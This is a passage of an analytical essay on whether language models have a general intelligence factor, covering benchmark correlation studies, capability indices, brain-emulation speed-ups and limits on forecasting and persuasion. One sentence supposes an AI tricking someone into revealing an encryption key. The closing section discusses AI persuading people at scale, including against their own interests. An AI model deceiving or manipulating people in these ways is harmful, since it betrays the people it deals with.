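To look for a general factor, a statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes a total of 5. She then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. This sum is the first principal component. Here the tests are all alike, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5, and the variance of the sum is

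(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 3.

The 5 is the number of tests, and the 20 is the number of pairs of different tests, counting each pair twice. The first component therefore accounts for 3/5, or 60%, of the total variance, and the other four account for 10% each. If the tests were unrelated, every component would account for 20%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on real sets of tests. That leaves plenty of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. In the example above, the best prediction of people's fifth scores from their other four would account for only 40% of the variance in the fifth scores.

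The factor still reflects more than performance on particular tests. Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that people's scores on the factor predict their exam results and job performance. Psychologists disagree about whether anything in the brain corresponds to the factor.

### A factor without a single cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. In a simple example, each person has 100 small abilities, and being good at one does not predict being good at another. Each test draws on 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Any two tests share about 25 abilities, so half of what determines one score also determines the other, and the tests correlate at about 0.5. With five such tests, the first component would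 account for about 60% of the variance, as in the earlier example.

Other explanations don't require a single cause either. Abilities might help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history, which makes further reading easier.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a broader criticism in his 2007 essay *g, a Statistical Myth*. If all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, it follows algebraically that the first component gives every test a positive weight. Finding such a component therefore adds no evidence for a single cause. Shalizi also argues that psychologists partly create the positive correlations, because they judge a new intelligence test by whether it agrees with the old ones.

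Shalizi is right about the algebra, but it doesn't guarantee positive correlations. People who are good with words could have been bad with numbers, but mostly they aren't. We can use this pattern for prediction without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for predicting the effect of a change. If every score depended on a single cause, such as the speed of neurons, improving it would raise every score. In Thomson's model, improving one small ability would raise about half the scores by a little and leave the rest unchanged.

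### Pinker on extrapolating from people

Pinker accepts the general factor as a measure of how people differ, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked why it shouldn't stay meaningful well beyond the highest human level. In a reply that Aaronson published, Pinker compared the factor to a magazine's overall rating of cars. He argued that a car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but that this doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle".

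He adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, we would have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and early AI programs beat people at vocabulary questions and other parts of IQ tests, but none of this helped anyone build a self-driving car.

The old programs, like the chess programs Chollet discusses, show that a pattern among people needn't hold among machines. But machines of one type might have a general factor of their own, as cars do. Manufacturers spend more on every part of an expensive car, and developers who spend more on training a language model may likewise improve it at most tasks at once. Researchers can check this by seeing whether models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others.

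### The general factor in language models

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), the most recent check, examines a single benchmark, MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It finds that models' ability in science and mathematics correlates at 0.965 with their ability in the other subjects. The two are nearly a single ability, although treating them as separate better predicts how models will answer.

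Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. They covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and work that resembles paid jobs. Zhu counted each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate entry, and 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would explain 81% of the variance, by the same calculation used for the five tests. It actually explained 79.4%.

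Zhu also predicted each of the four job-like benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. So the scores have more than one dimension, but the extra ones add little to the prediction. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees instead.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) also find a strong first factor, using other models and tests. Kearns also reviews earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Burnell and colleagues. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a strong first factor for creativity alone. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70%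 of the variance to one factor, but its statistical test allows up to three factors.

The table lists the main results, newest first. "Shared variance" leaves out variance specific to a single test, so percentages of shared variance aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% (74.5% of shared variance) |
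| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | From a leaderboard of 4,576 | 19 reasoning tasks | 72% of shared variance |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% of shared variance |

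Burnell and colleagues' figure is low partly because they divided the shared variance among three factors, which correlate with one another. Most of the other figures are higher than the 40–60% usually found in people.

### Why models' scores correlate

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Correlations between language models' abilities have a similar problem, since newer and larger models are better at nearly everything.

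Kearns found that the first factor in his data tracked model size, which accounted for about 47% of the factor's variation. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers mostly keep the sizes of leading models secret, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But with only 96 entries, this 15-point drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

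Whether to make such an adjustment depends on the question. A hospital choosing between two models released in the same month should make it, because the general trend won't help tell them apart. Someone forecasting what next year's models can do should not, because they are trying to predict the trend itself. If larger models really are better at both law and chemistry, the correlation between the two abilities is real even though size explains it.

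**Shared training.** Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping internet text, and that developers train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind. Two models from the same company may also share most of their design. Nineteen models are therefore much weaker evidence than nineteen people who grew up separately. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so public scores leave out failures that might have shown a different pattern.

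**Choice of benchmarks.** Most benchmarks consist of questions with easily marked answers, and a set of similar tests will produce a strong general factor. Tests that look different can help check whether this similarity explains the factor. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines 12 benchmarks designed to test whether models understand space and physical objects. Models' scores on the main component of these benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their performance on general benchmarks that weren't about the physical world. Either physical understanding rises with other abilities, or these tests don't measure it separately.

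Safety tests give a different result. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight benchmarks, and finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variance and that a good fit requires three. One benchmark falls at the opposite end of a factor from three others, because models that are strict about refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones. These benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so they don't show that abilities are independent, only that a strong general factor isn't guaranteed whenever researchers collect models' scores.

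### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer thinks the general factor in AI has already peaked. Comparing only models released in the same period removes most of the effect of time. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers pursuing different designs after a period in which everyone simply made models larger.

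With seven models in each group, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When most models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are small and largely due to luck, which lowers the correlations even if the abilities are as closely linked as before. In Zhu's 2026 data, on newer benchmarks, the first component held about the same share as in Krakauer's second group. This shows no sign of a further fall, but Zhu's models span a longer period, which tends to raise the correlations.

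Krakauer's further claim that abilities trade off against each other has a mathematical problem. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that knowledge trades off against programming, and competition mathematics against school arithmetic.

But arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so subtracting the first component leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those five differences add up to zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on another. This makes the average correlation about −0.25, even if no ability harms any other. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science at 0.59,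 and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53, which suggests two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the general factor to compare models that have taken different tests, giving each model one number on its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, describes the method and, as Zhu notes, places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale.

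The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer adjusts C for every model, and D and a for every benchmark, until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a = 1.

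| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

The method can compare an old model tested only on an easy benchmark with a new model tested only on a hard one, if enough other models were tested on both to estimate how much harder the second is. This is useful because developers stop using a benchmark once models score too high on it.

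However, the index discards each model's particular strengths. Suppose a model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The first score suggests a capability of 3 and the second a capability of 1. The single capability that best fits both scores is about 1.45, for which the expected scores are 81% and 37%. A second model that actually scored 81% and 37% would get the same index, although the two models have different abilities.

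The scale also has no natural connection to human ability. Adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so you can't tell from a model's index how close it is to the best human at anything. And because the method assumes a single dimension, producing one number is no evidence that AI has one general ability. Evidence would have to come from how closely the expected scores match the real ones.

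### Correlated but uneven

A set of models can have both a strong general factor and an uneven profile. Suppose the best human scores 95 on each of two tests, and three successive models score as follows.

| Model | Mathematics | Interpreting pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 75 | 20 |
| Third | 90 | 30 |

The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so a single component would explain all of the variance. Yet the third model is 5 points behind the best human at mathematics and 65 points behind at pictures. Factor analysis doesn't detect this difference because it first rescales every test to the same average. It can show that models better at one thing are better at another, but not how good they are at either.

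Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in the same study. They analysed the ten standard benchmarks and also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker completes a pattern in a three-by-three grid. People got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures and 43–44% when they were strings of symbols, whereas models generally did better with the symbols. In another, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to open a box unnecessarily. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one version that used only pictures, and 0.99 when it also got the same information in words.

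The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of the grid test barely correlated with that average (0.09). These figures are rough because they come from at most ten models, and as few as nine people took some versions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle pictures better.

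### Ten abilities, two scores

*A Definition of AGI* tests models on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
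| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten abilities improved and three stayed the same. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something new and remember it later.

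The totals depend on how one divides the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. Combining those three into one ability and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%. The scores for separate abilities are more useful, but they depend on the set-up a model runs in. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model did far better with a set-up that kept its earlier reasoning.

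The list of abilities comes from research on how people differ, and AI systems' abilities may not divide up in the same way. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) chose 18 capabilities relevant to work, including memory, planning and social understanding. They rated how much of each capability each benchmark question demands, from 0 to 5, and used models' answers to estimate the level at which each capability starts to fail. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of the bars in a competition.

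When researchers profiled six AI systems, scores varied more from one capability to another than from one model family to another, so rival companies' models tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. We would expect this if developers use similar methods and data, and it fits a strong general factor combined with an uneven profile. However, the result depends on the rating scales. Their designers set the levels partly by intuition about how many people could meet each demand, so a model might look weak at one capability because the scale for that capability is stricter.

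AI systems can also do well on hard, self-contained problems and poorly on longer projects. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on real research questions, and the original researchers rejected the results. In the same year, leading models approached full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. This is possibly because a mathematics problem with a definite answer is easy to mark and so easy to train for, whereas judging research takes an expert. There were only two case studies, and people's research gets rejected too, so we can't infer from them how far behind human researchers the agents were.

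### Are the gaps closing together?

The evidence so far suggests that language models are improving at most abilities, but at different speeds. In *A Definition of AGI*, the average score per ability rose from 2.7 to 5.7 out of 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the lowest score stayed at 0. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and many newer ones have appeared since.

The lowest score matters more than the average for the claim that AI could match the best human at every task, because falling short on one task is enough to miss that standard. The lowest score should rise about as fast as the average if the gaps between AI and the best humans are closing at similar rates, and more slowly if they are not.

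To find out, researchers would need to give the same wide range of tests to several generations of models, including tests of memory, pictures and projects that last for weeks. They would also need the best human score on each test, which hardly any of these studies provide. Haznitrama and colleagues, for instance, compared models with small groups of volunteers, and *A Definition of AGI* compares them with a well-educated adult. The tests would have to be hard enough that no model reached the top score. Otherwise an ability in which AI was far ahead would look the same as one in which it had only just caught up, and the gaps would seem to close together only because scores could go no higher.

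Such data would show whether abilities rise together but not why. To find out why, researchers can copy a model, which they can't do with a person, and train only the copy further on a single skill, such as programming. If the copy also improved at biology and at interpreting pictures, getting better at programming would improve other abilities, as Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion requires. If it improved only at programming and closely related work, abilities would probably rise together across finished models because developers improve many separate abilities at once. Developers could then stop improving some of them, and a high score in one area would no longer be a reliable warning of high ability in the others.

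## What the argument implies about the limits of AI

Whether or not abilities rise together, the argument that AI could match the best human at any task sets a lower bound on the best possible AI. Similarly, Javier Sotomayor's high jump record of 2.45 metres shows that a person can jump that high, but not whether anyone could jump 2.50 metres.

The bound may be higher than the best score anyone has achieved. If a computer could emulate any human brain, it could emulate the brains of people who might have been born but weren't. Some of them would probably have been better mathematicians than anyone who has lived, though nobody knows how much better.

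### Why emulation stops near the human level

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if we can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible because, as he notes, getting better at conceiving children won't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a perfect copy of a mathematician's brain would only be as good at mathematics as she is.

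He expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation comes first, something else has to take AI past the human level. He suggests running emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, modifying them, or studying them to learn how intelligence works.

Extra speed would help with any task that has a deadline. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain could fit almost three years of thought into a day. Chalmers doesn't count this as greater intelligence, but if the task is to prove a theorem by tomorrow, the faster system has more task ability.

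Copies would help when success is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a mathematician has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem in a month. If 20 copies of her work on it separately and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the copies would share her blind spots, so their chances wouldn't be fully independent. If she could never have solved the problem, a million copies working the same way wouldn't solve it either.

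Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that giving a brain emulation more computer memory would not increase its working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The limit seems to come partly from how the brain is organised, for example from how well it separates relevant information from irrelevant. Someone would have to change the emulated brain itself to raise the limit.

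### Was the brain near a limit?

Aaronson gives reasons to think that such changes could help. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply restricted the size of the human brain. Our ancestors also weren't selected for skill at algebraic number theory, which wouldn't have helped them survive. An emulated brain would not have to be born or carried around, and it could use far more than the 20 watts a living brain uses.

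This is good evidence that evolution stopped for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence, but it doesn't show that a larger brain would be much more intelligent. Sotala cites Yudkowsky's argument that if size were all that mattered, evolution would have got from chimpanzees to humans much faster, because brain size responds quickly to selection. But the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability didn't require an enormous increase in size. This suggests that the right changes could matter a great deal, though we can't tell from the comparison what those changes are.

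*why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a more striking version of the evolutionary argument. People built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as the cleverest of them could. We are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires, much as the first amphibians on land could barely live there. The timing is uncertain, since people with brains like ours lived for a very long time before anyone built a city, and climate or population may have caused the delay. Even so, being the first species to build a civilisation does not suggest that we are near the upper limit of intelligence.

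A critic could say that the brain is at a local maximum, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because there are so many ways to change a mind. He adds that designers can jump to a distant design without passing through the ones in between. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit. Evolution has never reversed this arrangement in our lineage, but an engineer designing a camera can put the wires behind the sensor.

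### How much is speed worth?

Aaronson's simulated Einstein thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Pinker argued in his first exchange with Aaronson that this would speed up science by much less than a factor of a thousand.

One reason is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether light needs a medium to travel through. Each extra choice doubles the number of possible theories, so ten extra choices multiply it by 1,024. A scientist who searches a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more choices in the same time. If she could already try every combination of 30 choices, she can now try every combination of 40, which is little help if the true theory involves 200. Pinker concludes that progress depends on searching in the right places.

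Aaronson replies that his Einstein already does this. He starts with a simulation of Einstein's brain, which would have all of Einstein's shortcuts, and then speeds it up.

Shortcuts also make speed more valuable. Suppose Einstein's judgement immediately rules out most of the options, leaving an average of 1.1 worth trying at each choice rather than 2. A thousandfold increase in speed would then let him cover about 72 more choices instead of ten, because 1.1⁷² is close to 1,000. Pinker's calculation is right for someone who searches blindly, but it greatly underestimates how much speed would help someone with good judgement.

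Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the original discussion, doubted that speed has much to do with genius. He thought that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. A faster Einstein might have written his great papers of 1905 in a day and finished general relativity within a week, but Davis didn't think we could be confident about how much more Einstein would have produced.

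Aaronson had already called it radical to assume that Einstein would achieve little more with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge. Davis has some evidence for his view, since the real Einstein spent much of his later life searching unsuccessfully for a unified theory. But the simulated Einstein would not have to spend a thousand years on the same idea. People could restart him as he was in 1905 and give him a different problem each time.

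### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's other reason is that science depends on experiments, and particle accelerators and clinical trials don't run faster because the scientists think faster. If w is the share of a project that researchers spend waiting for experiments, and everything else happens a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/1,000).

| Share spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed-up | New length of a ten-year project |
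|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.43 times | 7 years |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 5 years |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 1 year |
| 1% | 91 times | 40 days |

A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would be near the top of the table, and most pure mathematics would be below the bottom row. So how much a fast AI would speed up research depends on the kind of research.

The table is also based on the assumption that the AI needs the same experiments as the people it replaces. With more time to think between experiments, it might choose better ones. If it needed only half as many, the project in the first row would take three and a half years instead of seven. It could also run more experiments at the same time if it had enough laboratories.

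Some discoveries are possible without new data. Mateus Araújo, commenting on the exchange, argued that the theories Einstein needed for special relativity were in place by 1862, so a superintelligence could have discovered it 43 years early. This is easier to believe with hindsight, because physicists in 1862 had less reason to suspect that anything was wrong with their ideas of space and time. Testing a theory can also take longer than inventing it. Astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to check general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight.

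The same problem affects the "speed explosion", which Chalmers distinguishes from an intelligence explosion. Suppose human-level AIs take two years to design a computer twice as fast as the one they run on, and then move to the new one. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would prevent this. Manufacturing would slow it down much earlier. If building each new computer added a year, however fast its designers thought, ten doublings would take about 14 years. That thousandfold increase would still be remarkable, but each later doubling would take about a year, almost all of it spent on manufacturing.

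### Limits that apply to any machine

If a human can do a task perfectly, no AI could do it better, however intelligent it was. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against her. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that AI could match the best human at any task.

Missing data can set a limit well below a perfect score. Suppose two diseases cause the same symptoms, no test can distinguish them, and 60% of patients with those symptoms have the first one. Nobody can do better than always diagnosing the first, which is right 60% of the time. If the best physician already does this, AI can't improve on her until somebody invents a test. Inventing the test is a different task, and AI might be much better than people at it.

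Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only about 20 more days of useful forecasts, since ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Sotala mentions an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had produced girls, the twentieth century would have been very different, but there seems to be no way to know how.

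However, an AI might not need long forecasts to achieve its goals. A pilot who can't predict every gust of wind can still reach the right airport by correcting her course as she goes.

Some problems have definite answers but require too much computation to solve. A typical encryption key is a string of 128 binary digits, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried 10²⁰ keys a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and an AI might find one. It might also get the key more easily by tricking someone into revealing it.

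Physics limits computation as well, because a computer needs energy to run and signals can't travel faster than light. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if it used all the energy in its mass. That is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. No one could build such a machine in practice, but the physical limit on computing speed is far above the brain's estimated speed.

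These limits apply to people too, so they don't undermine the claim that AI could match the best human at any task. How far AI could exceed the best human depends on how close that person already is to the limit for the task. The best noughts and crosses players have reached it, but people try encryption keys by hand so slowly that a machine could be trillions of times faster and still fail to find the right one.

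### Chollet's ball

Chollet thinks people are already near the limit on intelligence itself. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet says it is a misconception to treat intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit. He says increasing it is less like "making the tower taller" than "making the ball rounder", and once a ball is nearly round, further improvements make little difference.

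Chollet's 2019 definition treats intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. A guessing game shows why such efficiency has a limit. One player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A guesser who halves the remaining numbers with each question needs at most ten. Someone who needs 12 could improve, but only slightly, and even a superintelligence could not reliably do it in five, because five answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities.

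A superintelligence could still play a million games while a person plays one. Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, and says people can mostly get these advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers.

Towell accepts that learning efficiency has a limit but disagrees that humans are close to it in general. By the "no free lunch" theorem, a learner can be near the optimum only for certain kinds of problem. Towell thinks evolution suited us to problems that we can break into a few parts, since we can consider only about seven things at once. Writing 500 variables in a notebook doesn't let anyone think about all of them together.

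Towell's main example is AlphaFold. The shape of a protein depends on how thousands of its parts affect each other, and scientists with supercomputers spent decades trying to predict these shapes before AlphaFold succeeded. The example shows that a machine can find patterns that people can't hold in their heads. It is weaker evidence about learning efficiency, because AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that scientists had already worked out. Chollet could also count AlphaFold as one of the external tools that people use.

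But if AlphaFold counts as a tool that extends human intelligence, Chollet's claim that people are near the limit implies little about the limits of AI. A person using a superhuman AI as a tool could do whatever the AI can do, so the claim could be true even if machines were far better than any unaided person.

Recent results also make it harder to believe that ordinary people are close to the limit on learning. GPT-6 Astra needed only about half as many moves as the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. Even if earlier training explains much of its success, people took far more moves than the minimum to learn those games.

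Chollet's view would matter more to the argument that AI could match the best human if intelligence meant only his ratio. Under the definition based on task ability, an AI that learned no more efficiently than we do, but ran a thousand times faster and never forgot anything, would surpass us at a huge number of tasks. Towell adds that we might be unable to follow its reasoning. We can test a predicted protein structure in a laboratory without understanding how AlphaFold found it, but many plans would be harder to check before we carried them out.

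### How much better could prediction get?

Sotala asks how far AI could improve on human experts if intelligence is largely the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. He accepts that the world's unpredictability limits any mind, because looking further ahead means considering exponentially more possibilities and making exponentially more measurements, but he says people may not be close to those limits. He is responding to an argument that even a superhuman mind would soon reach them, so greater intelligence would not be of much use.

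He first looks at how people become experts. They learn to recognise patterns, often without being able to explain them. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant was fighting what appeared to be a kitchen fire. It was hotter and quieter than he expected, and water did little. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know about.

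People acquire this kind of skill only where they get clear feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become real experts, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts generally perform badly. An intelligence analyst, for example, may never find out whether a judgement was right. An AI in the same job would have the same problem, so in some fields its progress would depend on better records of what happened, and extra computing power would help little.

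Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, as evidence that prediction can improve. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the EU. Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters, although most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

The project used Brier scores, which measure the error in a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, you take the difference between each probability and what happened, square it and add the results. If you say there is an 80% chance of rain and it rains, your score is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer every time to get the same score.

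| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

The questions changed from year to year, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement. But the superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Sotala argues that they can't have done this by considering exponentially more possibilities, because some spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions.

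He thinks AI could go further by keeping track of more causes at once. According to Klein, the scenarios people imagine usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. An AI could include many more causes in an explicit model and correct the model after each mistake.

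An AI could also investigate several parts of a question in parallel. Teams of forecasters beat individuals with similar training by 0.02 to 0.08 Brier points in the second year, even though team members had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only by writing to each other. Parts of one AI could share their findings much faster.

Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence despite the limits on prediction. His evidence is that superforecasters predict much better than most people, which shows that most people are well below the limit but not that superforecasters are. Superforecasters may be close to the best possible accuracy for questions about the coming year, and Tetlock reports that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

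### A prediction of a low ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a ceiling of this kind. They think much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

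Experiments could show that this claim is wrong, which makes it more useful than a general claim that intelligence has limits. It is also compatible with the argument that AI could match the best human. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at these two tasks, and AI could do equally well without contradicting them.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are strong evidence against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general.

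The debate and donation results don't quite refute the prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind in a debate needn't harm you. The donation result comes closer because giving costs money, but many donors are glad to have given. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something they later regretted, such as buying a worthless product, and researchers can't ethically do much of that. They could at least ask donors a month later whether they wished they had kept the money. If AI's advantage came mostly from donors who regretted giving, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

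An AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. This shows that AI can compete with good human forecasters, but luck plays a part in any single tournament, since someone would come first even if 20 equally skilled forecasters entered. The prediction also allows the people to work as a team and use simple tools, and beating every individual entrant doesn't show that an AI would beat their combined forecast. A better test would compare AI with a team of superforecasters on several hundred geopolitical questions, with both sides agreeing beforehand how large a difference would be meaningful.

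Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore still be right about forecasting and about the narrow kind of persuasion they had in mind. But the persuasion results are a reason not to infer a limit from how well the best people have done so far. Before the experiment, one might have thought that professional canvassers had already found most of what works.

Even if there is a limit to how accurate one forecast or how persuasive one conversation can be, an AI could still gain a large advantage over many of them. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets is barely better than chance on any one bet, but after 1,000 bets of $100 each she can expect to be $10,000 ahead. A canvasser can speak to perhaps 50 people a day, while an AI that was only as persuasive as the best canvasser could speak to millions at once.
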